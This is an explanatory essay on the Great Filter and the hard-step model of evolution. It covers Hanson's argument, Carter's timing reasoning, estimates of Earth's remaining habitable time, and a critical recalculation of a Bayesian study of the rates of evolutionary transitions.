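# Estimating the Strength of the Great Filter from the Origin of Life, Opposable Thumbs and Other Evolutionary Steps

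## What the Great Filter is and how its strength is measured

The Great Filter is the sum of all the obstacles that stop lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, named it in his essay *The Great Filter* (1998), but the puzzle behind it is older. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where all the aliens were. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) traces the argument from Fermi through Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 to David Brin, who in 1983 called the lack of any sign of aliens the Great Silence. Hanson added that if no planet in sight has produced a visibly spreading civilisation, the obstacles must have some minimum total size, and whatever part of that total humanity has not already passed still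 lies ahead.

### The argument of 1998

Hanson reasons from life on Earth, which has spread into every niche it could reach. It takes only a few members of a species to try a new niche. He expects humanity's descendants to spread in the same way. Most may prefer to stay home, but if some leave and nobody stops them, they will settle the planets, then the stars, then other galaxies. He puts the chance of this happening within the next million years at better than one in a thousand.

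The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in *Where Are They?* (2008) that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy in a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they would need perhaps twenty million. These are short times compared with the billions of years by which many planets are older than Earth, so a slow start or a few collapses would not have held back every civilization.

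Settlers on that scale would also change what they settled. They might turn asteroids into solar collectors, enclose whole stars or take them apart, and the light that reaches Earth would be different. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, and they explain stars and galaxies very well by dead physical processes. (How much a silent sky can prove is a matter of dispute, and some astronomers think the search has barely begun.) Hanson concludes that among the billion trillion stars in view, none has yet given rise to a lasting expansion. Somewhere on the path from dead matter to that point, then, there must be at least one very improbable step. His best guess at the path has nine:

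1. A suitable star system, with organic chemicals in it
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single cells, like bacteria
4. Complex single cells, including those with a nucleus
5. Sex
6. Bodies made of many cells
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonies through space

He says the list is incomplete. The seventh item alone covers brains, hands and tool use, any of which might be a separate obstacle. If dead matter can also become starfaring life by quite different paths, the puzzle gets worse, because the filter on the path he lists must then be even larger.

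The argument is forceful because each step has a plausible explanation. Biologists have outlined how molecules began to copy themselves and how cells became complex, and technological optimists have outlined how people might reach the stars. Together, these accounts predict many visible civilizations, but we see none. At least one account must therefore be badly wrong, though we can't tell which from the argument alone.

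### Counting in orders of magnitude

Products of very small chances are awkward to handle, so it helps to take logarithms. The strength of a step is minus the base-10 logarithm of the chance of passing it, for a planet that has already passed the steps before:

strength = −log₁₀(chance of passing)

Strength is measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A chance of 1 in 10 has a strength of 1, a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a strength of 3, and a certainty has a strength of 0. Because this scale is logarithmic, multiplying the chances of successive steps is equivalent to adding their strengths.

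If three steps have chances of 1 in 10, 1 in a million and 1 in 2, their strengths are 1, 6 and 0.3 orders of magnitude. These add up to 7.3, which matches the combined chance of 1 in 20 million. If each of a billion trillion (10²¹) stars had one try, about fifty trillion would pass all three steps. To bring the expected number down to about one, other steps would have to supply the remaining 13.7 of the 21 orders of magnitude.

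The figure of 21 orders of magnitude is rough. Bostrom multiplies 100 billion stars in the galaxy by 100 billion galaxies and gets 22 orders. Hanson's later blog post, *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, counts 80 factors of two for the stars in the observable universe and 60 for those within a billion light years, or about 24 and 18 orders. If life can drift from star to star, the filter would have to be stronger, since one early success could seed many places and the remaining steps would have to stop life in all of them.

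Many modest barriers can add up to a strong filter. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Lacki imagines a society that must survive about 70 independent crises to reach the stars, each with even odds. A crisis that destroys half of all civilisations adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude to the filter, but 70 of them add 21, enough to explain why we see no other civilisations.

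### What lies behind and what lies ahead

Humanity is at the eighth of the nine steps. The past filter is everything before that point, and the future filter is everything after it. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) express the argument with three variables. N is the number of planets that might support life, p is the chance that one of them reaches our level, and q is the chance that a civilisation at our level goes on to become visible across the universe. We see no such civilisation, so N × p × q is not a very large number. The combined strength of the past and future filters must therefore roughly match or exceed the logarithm of N.

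The easier the past steps were, the more of the filter lies ahead. If the three steps in the example above made up the whole past filter, the future filter would have to be about 13.7 orders of magnitude, and humanity's chance of spreading through space would be around 1 in 50 trillion. If the past filter came to 21 orders or more, there need not be any future filter. Hanson (2010) pointed out in *Beware future filters* that even if only a tenth of the filter remained, the chance of getting through would be less than 1%, because with more than 10²⁰ stars in view, a tenth is over two orders of magnitude.

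The past filter can also be estimated from an assumption about the future. In a letter to Inference (2022), Hanson supposes that a civilisation like ours has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanently visible across its galaxy within ten million years. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars. If the lack of any visible civilisation means that fewer than a thousand were to be expected, then fewer than 1 star in 200 can have produced life at our level, which is a past filter of at least 2.3 orders of magnitude. Including the nearest hundred thousand galaxies raises that to 5.3. These lower bounds are conservative because he chose generous inputs, and they depend entirely on the one-in-a-million guess. If expansion is far less likely than that, the calculation no longer requires a past filter.

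This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile. If life began independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun on millions across the galaxy, and the origin of life could not account for much of the filter. The missing orders of magnitude would have to come from later steps, some of them still ahead of us. Fossil bacteria would rule out only the first few steps as major parts of the filter, while a fossil vertebrate would rule out nearly all the past ones. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* states generally that a discovery of life elsewhere is "worse news" the closer that life has come to human civilisation.

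Humanity's chances also depend on how evenly the filter is spread across steps. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* considers a filter of 60 factors of two and 15 candidate steps, 10 in the past and 5 in the future. If the filter is spread evenly, each step gets four factors of two, so twenty lie ahead and humanity's chance of getting through them is about one in a million. If the same total is instead concentrated in one unknown step, there is a two-in-three chance that humanity has already passed it.

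### Steps with many tries and steps with one

Some steps in the Great Filter can be tried repeatedly. An ocean of microbes that fails to hit on some innovation this year has about the same chance of hitting on it next year. Other steps come with a single chance. If a planet does not form around the right sort of star, waiting will not help. Hanson called the two kinds "trial and error" and "discrete" steps in 1998, and *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?* (Hanson 2020) calls them "try-try" and "try-once" steps. Biology may contain try-once steps as well. For instance, if early life settled on a poor genetic code, organisms using that code might have become too well established for a better one to replace it.

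The strength of a step that life can retry depends on the time available. Let τ be the expected transition time, the average wait once the step has become possible, and W the time the planet has left for it. If the chance per year is constant, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−W/τ), which is close to W/τ when τ is much longer than W. With an expected wait of 100 billion years and one billion years left, the chance is about 1% and the strength about 2. With ten billion years left, the strength is about 1. If the expected wait is 100 million years, success within a billion years is practically certain. A single-chance step, however, has the same strength no matter how long the planet lasts. A "hard step" is a necessary step whose expected wait is much longer than the habitable window, the period in which the planet can support the life in question.

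Hanson used both kinds of step in a rough budget for the whole filter. From the fossil record he guessed that there were about nine hard biological steps (not the nine items on his list), and he added two single-chance ones: getting the right planet around the right star, and not destroying ourselves soon. If each of the eleven lets through one planet in a hundred, the total is 22 orders of magnitude. Each biological step would then have an expected wait of about 30 billion years, whereas he thought a typical one had taken about 0.3 billion on Earth. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, compare the same product with some 10²² stars and observe that it would leave humanity alone in the observable universe by an outrageous fluke. Hanson split the filter evenly only to simplify the sum, and did not claim to know how much of it lies in the last step. The dates of the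 earlier steps are of limited help because, as he illustrates with a row of locks, very hard steps take no longer than moderately hard ones on planets that succeed.

### Reasoning from one planet

The natural way to measure a step's strength would be a base rate, which is how often the step happens when it has the chance. An insurer, for example, estimates the risk of a kitchen fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of kitchens. The choice of what to divide by can change the answer completely. If a trait arises in one animal lineage in a million, a planet with ten million lineages should expect it to arise ten times, so its strength as an obstacle for planets is close to zero even though it is rare among lineages.

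Earth is the only case we have for estimating how often planets produce intelligent life, and it is a success. A sample of one would be weak evidence even if it had been drawn at random, which it was not. A reporter who asks runners at the finish line of a marathon whether they finished will hear yes every time, whether the whole field finished or nine-tenths dropped out. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect. Bostrom applies it to Earth, arguing that whether intelligent life arises on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, every observer comes from a planet where it arose.

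The distortion can be large. In his letter to Inference, Hanson lets planets differ in their chance of producing life at our level, with the chances following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Planets with better chances supply more of the successes. If one standard deviation is a factor of 20, his formula makes the median chance among successful planets about 8,000 times the median among all planets. Hanson still concludes that Earth is probably a fairly typical success, so any estimate of its chances constrains the chances elsewhere. In reply, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver rejects the category of "advanced life" because it has exactly one known member species. He argues that asking how often other planets produce it is like asking how often they produce Asian elephants. This seems a strong objection to steps that people define by looking at humans. It is a much weaker objection to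 the origin of life, because life on any inhabited planet must have started there or come from somewhere else where it started.

Evidence that doesn't establish a base rate can still change an estimate through Bayesian updating. This means multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose someone gives overnight rain a one-in-four chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and wakes to a wet street. If the street is wet after nine in ten rainy nights but only one in ten dry nights, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 3 and the chance that it rained is 75%. By Bostrom's reasoning, our own existence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between "intelligence is common" and "intelligence is rare", provided the universe is big enough to produce somebody in either case, so it doesn't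 change the odds, though other philosophers weigh this evidence differently.

Updating requires a prior, and a common choice when the unknown might be almost any size is the log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. For a painting that could be worth anything from £10 to £1 million, it gives each tenfold price band a one in five chance, whereas a prior spread evenly over pounds puts 90% of the probability above £100,000. Similarly, if the prior for the chance of passing an evolutionary step is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it gives a 90% probability, before any evidence, that the chance is better than one in ten. A log-uniform prior from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 gives that only 5%. Lowering the bottom of the range to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ reduces this to 1% and raises the median strength from 10 orders of magnitude to 50. When evidence is thin, the choice of lower bound can easily affect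 the result more than the evidence does. Verendel and Häggström similarly found that whether alien life would be bad news for humanity depended critically on the prior.

Wilman and colleagues say that nobody can calculate the probability of any of these steps directly, because we know of only one inhabited planet. Estimates must therefore rely on the dates of events in Earth's history, the chemistry of the first living things, how often traits evolved independently, the lack of any detected extraterrestrial civilizations, and our own existence.

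## The hard-step model and what the spacing of past steps reveals

Earth has had liquid water for about 4.4 billion years. The Sun brightens as it ages and will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in another one or two billion years, so humans arrived fairly late in the time available. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter argued that this lateness is evidence about how unlikely we were to evolve.

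Carter, and later Bostrom, accepted that our existence alone does not show whether life is common. The date of our arrival is more informative, because observers could appear early or late in their star's life.

### Carter's coincidence

When Carter wrote, astronomers estimated the Sun's total lifetime at about ten billion years, and Earth was nearly five billion years old. Intelligence had therefore taken about half of the Sun's lifetime to evolve. This is odd because nothing obvious connects the two timescales. Nuclear fusion determines how long a star burns, while mutation, selection and luck determine how long intelligence takes to evolve. One process could easily have been a thousand or a trillion times slower than the other.

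*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) presents Carter's reasoning as a choice between three cases. In one, evolution usually needs much less time than a star provides. But if intelligence typically took 100 million years, it should have appeared on Earth more than four billion years ago.

The typical time might instead be close to the star's lifetime, which would fit the date, but only by coincidence. If the typical time could be anything from a million to 10²⁰ years, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the chance that it falls within a factor of three of the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime is about 7%.

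The remaining possibility is that evolution usually needs far longer to produce observers than a star like the Sun lasts. Most planets then never produce them. The few that do must do so before their star dies, so observers there will find that their evolution took about as long as the star's lifetime. This explains the match without a coincidence, and Carter preferred it.

The argument assumes that the two timescales are independent. If a slow change in the planet, such as the build-up of oxygen, set the pace of evolution, a long wait does not necessarily mean the odds were low.

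Carter concluded that the chain of events leading to humans included at least one very improbable step, but probably no more than two. The upper limit came from a simple model of when these hard steps happen on planets where all of them occur.

### The model

A single hard step with an expected wait of 100 billion years has about a 1% chance of happening in the first billion years. Its chance of happening in the fifth billion is nearly the same, 0.96%, because it probably still hasn't happened by then. So if we learn that the step happened within a window of five billion years, it is about equally likely to have happened at any time in that window, and its average date is about the middle. A step with an expected wait of 100 trillion years is about a thousand times less likely to happen in the window, but if it does, its average date is also about the middle.

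Now let there be n hard steps. Each has a rate λ, which is one divided by its expected wait, and all of them must happen within a window of length T. Each step on its own would have a chance of about λT. Multiplying these gives the chance that all n events happen in some order. Evolution needs them in one particular order out of n! possible ones (n! is n × (n−1) × … × 1), so the product has to be divided by n!:

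chance of finishing ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

If five steps each have an expected wait of 100 billion years, the chance that all five happen in order within 5.4 billion years is about 1 in 260 million. This is a filter strength of 8.4 orders of magnitude. The required order accounts for 2.1 of them, because each later step can happen only in the time remaining after the earlier ones.

The same reasoning shows when the steps happen. On planets that finish, the dates are like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the time left over at the end. To see that all the gaps have the same average length, drop n + 1 points on a circle instead, where no gap is special, and then cut the circle open at one of the points. The average gap is therefore

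T / (n + 1)

and the average date of the step in position r is r × T / (n + 1). The rates have dropped out of both formulas. The time left over is also, on average, as long as the wait for any one of the hard steps.

Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, each with ten numbers.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
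|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Someone who saw only the successes could tell that the first two locks were easy, because they took roughly their usual time. But the fourth and fifth locks would look equally hard, although one is ten times harder than the other. If the last lock had ten dials instead of five, its expected time would be ten million hours and success would be 100,000 times rarer, but the average times in the right-hand column would hardly change.

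These are averages over many successes, and single cases vary widely. Hanson found that the standard deviation of each duration was at least 76% of its mean. He found similar results when the window closes at a random time.

### How long Earth has left

Researchers can use climate models to estimate the last gap, the time between our arrival and the end of the habitable window. Here, the window ends when complex life would die out if humans had no effect on how long it survived.

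Heat threatens plants and the animals that eat them, and so does a shortage of carbon dioxide. Rain carries the gas out of the air and reacts with silicate rocks in a process called weathering. The carbon ends up in carbonate on the sea floor until volcanoes release it. Warmth speeds up weathering, so a brighter Sun should reduce the carbon dioxide in the air, which keeps the planet cooler but may starve its plants.

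James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated in 1982 that this would happen in only 100 million years. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the figure to 900 million in 1992, because some plants, such as maize, can live on much less carbon dioxide than most. Much of the later work on hard steps takes its "one billion years" from their result.

*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) estimates that plants could survive for up to another 1.86 billion years. It lowers the minimum carbon dioxide they need from 10 parts per million to 2.9, which alone lengthens the 1992 estimate to 1.3 billion years. It also draws on recent evidence that weathering depends only weakly on temperature. If so, carbon dioxide stops falling before plants starve, and they eventually die of heat instead. The heat limit is uncertain. Earlier work used 50°C,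 while Graham and colleagues used 65°C. One desert shrub photosynthesises at close to its best rate at 50°C, and a grass from hot springs can survive repeated exposure to 65°C with the help of a fungus that carries a virus.

Their climate model treated the planet as a single point. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional model and reached similar figures. If weathering responds weakly to temperature, plants last 1.68 to 1.87 billion years, depending on their heat tolerance. If it responds strongly, they last 1.35 billion years with the old limit of 10 parts per million, or 1.84 billion if some plants can survive on one part per million.

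The oceans might not last that long. In a runaway greenhouse, warming evaporates water, and the extra water vapour causes more warming until the oceans are gone. In one three-dimensional model this starts in 1.1 billion years, and in another it starts in 2.19 billion. The best estimate of the time left now seems to be 1.3 to 1.9 billion years, but the old figure of one billion is still possible.

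### How many hard steps

If n hard steps take up n gaps and one gap remains, then n is roughly the time used divided by the time left.

With four or five billion years left, as Carter assumed in 1983, this gives about one hard step. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts that he allowed two but no more because, with three or more, intelligence should arrive very near the end of the Sun's life, and the Sun had too much time left for that.

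The shorter estimate of the time left, one billion years, raised the estimated number of hard steps. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, put it below ten, with a best guess of four. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, got a range of four to eight from the time left and narrowed it to five or six using the fossil record. He would count the origin of life as the sixth step if it happened on Mars, where conditions may have been suitable earlier, and meteorites then carried life to Earth. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, David Waltham found that even twelve steps were within a 95% confidence interval.

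The longer estimates of Earth's remaining habitable time lower the number of hard steps again. Graham and colleagues divide 4.4 billion years by 1.86 billion and get 2.4, so they suggest two or three hard steps. If Earth became continuously habitable only 3.9 billion years ago because of heavy asteroid bombardment, the result is 2.1. Dividing 4.4 billion years by Haqq-Misra and Wolf's shortest lifetime, 1.35 billion years, gives 3.3. Carter had already written in 2007 that a two-step model would be "a better bet" if two billion years or more remained.

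These numbers are all very imprecise, because each comes from a single gap, and single gaps vary a lot. In the model, the chance that at least a fraction f of the window is left after the last step is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this to Earth, with habitability starting 4.4 billion years ago.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of at least 1 billion years left | Chance of at least 1.86 billion years left |
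|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 70% |
| 2 | 66% | 49% |
| 3 | 54% | 35% |
| 5 | 36% | 17% |
| 8 | 19% | 6% |
| 12 | 9% | 1.5% |

With five hard steps, the chance of having at least as much time left as the new estimate gives is about one in six, which is hardly low enough to reject five steps. Our arrival date is only 1.2 times as likely with three hard steps as with five, but about six times as likely with three as with twelve. The longer lifetime is therefore good evidence against twelve hard steps, but it does little to distinguish three from five.

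Estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable count against Hanson's original total of about nine hard steps. He pointed out that the steps' typical duration of 0.3 billion years implied that Earth would remain habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. If gaps averaged that much, the chance of a billion years or more being left would be at most about 4%. The shortest estimate published since 1992 that Graham and colleagues list is 0.5 billion years.

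### Comparing the model with the fossil record

The model also predicts when the earlier steps should have happened. Carter's six-step version uses a list of major transitions that he took largely from the palaeontologist William Schopf. The table compares their dates with the averages for six hard steps. (Ga means billion years, and cyanobacteria are bacteria that release oxygen when they photosynthesise.)

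| Candidate step | Date on Earth (Ga ago) | Average date with 1 Ga left | Average date with 1.86 Ga left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.5 or earlier | 3.6 Ga ago | 3.5 Ga ago |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.5 | 2.9 Ga ago | 2.6 Ga ago |
| Cells with a nucleus | 1.8 to 2.5 | 2.1 Ga ago | 1.7 Ga ago |
| Sex | 1.2 | 1.3 Ga ago | 0.8 Ga ago |
| Large animals | 0.6 | 0.5 Ga ago | 0.1 Ga from now |
| Humans | 0 | 0.2 Ga from now | 1.0 Ga from now |

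The fit is close if one billion years remain, and Hanson regards this as strong support for the model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to critics, he argues that without several hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the major steps to be roughly evenly spread and for the gaps between them to match the time remaining. The fit is looser if 1.86 billion years remain, which is more than twice the average gap of 0.8 billion years in Carter's list.

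The fit may also be too good, because the steps are more evenly spaced than random points usually are. Six random points in a window of 5.4 billion years would leave, on average, a shortest gap of about 0.1 billion years and a longest gap of about 2 billion. In Carter's list, every gap from the cyanobacteria to the end of the window is at least 0.6 billion years, which has less than a 1% chance of happening under the model. People who divide Earth's history into great episodes probably pick events that are far apart. If so, the even spacing comes partly from how the list was made and is weaker evidence than it looks.

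Hanson's 1998 list had gaps of about 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years, which he considered roughly consistent with the model. A version with only two steps also fits. Assuming Earth has about two billion habitable years left, *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) puts the steps about 2.2 billion years apart and names the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen first built up in the air, as a strong contender for the first. It happened about 2.4 billion years ago, close to where the model would put it, but the model allows so much scatter that two dates are easy to fit.

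The dates of past steps are also uncertain. Hanson notes that the oldest fossils are about as old as the oldest rocks that could have preserved any, so life may have begun much earlier. Large complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen became plentiful, but they may have evolved long before in small populations and spread only when conditions suited them. Some candidate steps would leave no fossils. Nautilus, a science magazine, lists seven candidates that Watson considered, including the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes and the origin of the genetic code.

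The model is more informative about events that came close together. Hanson infers that our ancestors passed at most one hard step of the trial-and-error kind in the last hundred million years. If there were five hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, the chance that the last two both fell within the past hundred million years is about 9%, and the chance that the last three did is about 0.3%. So if grasping hands, large brains and language all arose in that period, it is unlikely that each was a separate hard step. Hanson suggests they could still make up one hard step together, if the difficulty was combining features such as a large brain and good hands in one animal.

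### Why the dates do not give the size of the filter

A short enough wait is evidence that a step was easy, because with five hard steps in the same window, any given one has less than a 1% chance of taking under ten million years. A long wait suggests that the step may have been hard, but it doesn't show how hard. A step with an expected wait of 20 billion years would look the same in the fossil record as one with an expected wait of 20 trillion trillion years.

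Graham and colleagues suggest that having two or three hard steps rather than five could make intelligence less difficult to evolve, and so more common, than some earlier work claimed. That follows if each step is about as hard as before. But they add that even a single hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare. Five steps with expected waits ten times as long as the window have a combined strength of about 7 orders of magnitude, whereas two steps with expected waits ten billion times as long as the window have a strength of about 20, nearly enough to account for the whole Great Filter.

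Hanson's proposal of nine biological steps, each with an expected wait of 30 billion years, lies between these. Wilman and colleagues observe that if he is right, the filter is simply time, since nothing blocks life's progress but each step normally takes longer than the universe has existed. The spacing of the steps on Earth can't show whether 30 billion years is even roughly right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore reverse Carter's calculation by fixing the number of steps in advance and estimating the rate of each.

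## Estimating the rates of four evolutionary transitions at once

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four steps because humans could not exist without them and nobody knows how often they happen. The steps are the origin of life, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence, including language. They use the dates of these steps to estimate all four rates together, and from those rates they estimate the chance that a planet like Earth gets through the whole series.

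### The calculation

The model gives each step a constant chance per year, starting when the step before it is complete. If β is the expected transition time, the probability density of a wait of length t is

(1/β) × e^(−t/β)

and multiplying the four densities shows how well any set of four expected times predicts Earth's history.

In the main version, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appears 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8, sex 1.2, and intelligence today. The four waits are 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years. Another billion years remain, so the whole window is 5.2 billion years. Some of these dates are uncertain. Possible traces of life go back 4.1 billion years, and sex may have arisen together with eukaryotes, although the first firm evidence of it comes from fossil red algae 1.2 billion years old.

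Each expected time gets a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ Ga. The lower end is a few minutes, about the shortest time in which bacteria can divide. The upper end is about 700 million times the age of the universe. The authors admit that this upper end is arbitrary, but argue that such long waits are plausible because a step might need a rare combination of many parts.

Finally, because nobody could observe a history in which one of the steps failed, they divide the product of the four densities by the chance that all four steps finish within the window.

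### Why the dates cannot rule out very long waits

To see the effect of that division in the simplest case, suppose a single step took 1 billion years on a planet with a window of 5 billion years.

| Expected time (Ga) | Density at a wait of 1 Ga | Chance of finishing within 5 Ga | Density divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | nearly 1 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
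| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000050 | 0.20 |

An expected time of 0.1 billion years predicts the observed wait very badly. An expected time of a million billion years predicts it about half as well as the best value does, and longer expected times do no worse. As the expected time grows, the probability density of the observed wait and the chance of finishing within the window shrink by the same factor, so their ratio approaches 1 divided by the length of the window. For n steps in a window of length L, the ratio approaches n!/Lⁿ, which is the density of n points placed uniformly at random on a line of length L and sorted.

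Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain what such a division means, using the origin of life as an example. The division treats our existence as already known, so rates are judged only by how well they predict the dates. Their formula also includes the probability that at least one habitable planet in the universe produces observers. This probability is close to 1 over most of the range of rates and drops only when the step is so improbable that probably no planet would produce them. In a big universe, the expected wait must therefore be extremely long before this factor reduces its support.

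### What the dates changed

The study reports the probability, before and after updating on the dates, that the transition rates would give a planet like Earth a reasonable chance of completing the transitions. In the table below, the middle columns show the figures from the study's table for the four-step model, and the last two show an approximate recalculation from the same prior and dates.

| Chance of completing all four steps | Published, before | Published, after | Recalculated, before | Recalculated, after |
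|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 0.39 | 0.014 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The columns disagree because the published thresholds don't fit the stated prior. Even if two steps each have the longest expected time the prior allows, 10¹⁰ Ga, the chance of finishing both is about 1 in 10¹⁹. The published table puts 6% of the two-step prior below 1 in 10²⁴, which is therefore impossible. Replacing the powers of ten with powers of e (about 2.718) reproduces all nine of the table's prior figures to within about 0.01. The table therefore seems to use thresholds of e⁻², e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁴, or roughly 1 in 7, 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 26 billion.

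The recalculated figures still support the main conclusion that, under the stated assumptions, a planet like Earth is very unlikely to have even a 1% chance of producing intelligence. They give much less support to the more dramatic claim that the chance is below 1 in 10²⁴, which would probably leave us alone among the stars of the observable universe. The probability that the chance is this low falls from 89% with the published figures to about 15% with the recalculated ones.

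The dates rule out fast rates almost completely, because a step that usually takes a thousand years will not take two billion. They hardly distinguish between typical times longer than a few billion years, so in that range the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. The prior's ceiling therefore largely determines the estimated strength of the filter. With a ceiling of 10¹⁰ Ga, the median combined strength of the four steps is about 18 orders of magnitude. The same fossil dates would give about 8 with a ceiling of 10⁵ Ga and about 37 with one of 10²⁰ Ga.

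The floor of the prior, by contrast, makes the evidence look more powerful than it is. If the shortest allowed time were a million years instead of a few minutes, the results after updating would be the same, since the dates rule out anything faster. But the prior probability of a better than 1 in 7 chance would be roughly 0.01 instead of 0.18, so the drop to 0.0003 would be much smaller.

Adding steps also lowers the prior probability of that same 1 in 7 chance, because each additional step might be slow. The prior falls from 0.42 with two steps to 0.27 with three and 0.18 with four. Updating on the dates lowers the probability to 0.026 for the two-step model (the origin of life and intelligence) and 0.0022 for the three-step model, which adds eukaryotes. If sex arrived with eukaryotes and was never a separate obstacle, the relevant figure is 0.0022, about seven times the four-step figure.

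### How low the ceiling would have to be

Since the ceiling matters so much, the paper also calculates how low it would have to be for intelligence to look likely. The table gives the longest expected time the prior could allow for each step. The published headings are 1% and 10%, but the two-step entries fit 1 in 7 and 37%, which suggests the same mistake.

| Steps | 10% probability that the chance exceeds 1 in 7 | 50% probability that it exceeds 1 in 7 | 10% probability that it exceeds 37% | 50% probability that it exceeds 37% |
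|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63,000 Ga | 63 Ga | 1,300 Ga | 16 Ga |
| 3 | 250 Ga | 16 Ga | 40 Ga | 6 Ga |
| 4 | 63 Ga | 10 Ga | 16 Ga | 4 Ga |

The four-step model gives even odds that the chance is better than 1 in 7 only if we are sure in advance that no step has an expected time above 10 billion years, about twice Earth's window. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call such limits unrealistically small, which seems right for a step whose mechanism is unknown. The published limits are somewhat too strict, however. For two steps, a 10% probability of a true 1% chance needs a ceiling of around 10⁸ Ga, not 63,000 Ga. Independent evidence about a step's chemistry or biology would also justify a lower ceiling, but the dates can't provide it.

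### If oxygen held back the last steps

A constant chance per year is a crude assumption. Oxygen reached levels that could support humans only within about the last 800 million years, so animals like us may have been impossible for most of Earth's history.

The study tests an extreme version of this idea. It sets the chance of vertebrates on land to zero until 0.8 Ga ago, and the chance of intelligence to zero until those vertebrates appear 0.34 Ga ago. Under these assumptions, both steps happened fairly soon after they became possible, so the probability of fast rates rises considerably. Slow rates remain possible for the same reason as before. The study still puts over 60% of the probability on rates that give intelligence a chance below 1 in 10¹². If the model has only those two steps, that threshold also seems to be mislabelled, and the correct value is nearer 1 in 160,000.

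This variant doesn't explain why oxygen rose so late. If its rise depended on an improbable event, the difficulty has only moved to another step. If oxygen would eventually build up on any planet with photosynthesis, the long delay isn't evidence of a filter. The paper argues that a rival model must also explain why eukaryotes and other steps came late, not only why intelligence did, and that chance is the simpler explanation. Its calculation doesn't test whether chance is simpler.

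### What would overturn the result

Finding that a step happened a second time independently would change the estimate most. If a step has an expected time β and has been possible for a time τ, the chance that it happens at least once more is 1 − e^(−τ/β). Life has had about 3.8 billion years to arise a second time. The chance that it did is about 61% if the expected time is 4 billion years, and about 1 in 260,000 if it is a million billion years. A second origin, unlike the date of a step, is therefore stronger evidence against a proposed expected time the longer that time is. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so the authors don't regard it as a candidate for an astronomically rare step.

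Earlier fossils would narrow the estimates much less. Even if eukaryotes were found from 3 billion years ago, expected times of more than 1,000 billion years would remain possible. A date alone could rule out extremely long expected times only if it showed that a step happened within some tens of millions of years of becoming possible. For the origin of life, evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough.

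Even that depends on the model. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds disasters that can undo a step. In its model, six steps each have an expected time of a thousand planetary lifetimes, and catastrophes can wipe out early life until it has passed the second step. When there are 100 catastrophes per planetary lifetime, the first two steps happen very close together on the planets that succeed, because life that took longer would have gone extinct. Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect. The speed of a step is therefore good evidence that it was easy only if nothing was likely to interrupt it. This also weakens the inference, from the even spacing of hard steps, that at most one or two of them fell within the past 500 million years.

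A much longer future for Earth would also undermine the result, since our arrival would no longer be late. The newer estimate of 1.86 billion years left is not nearly long enough to do that. It lowers the support for extremely slow rates, relative to rates fast enough for the transitions to finish reliably, by a little under half.

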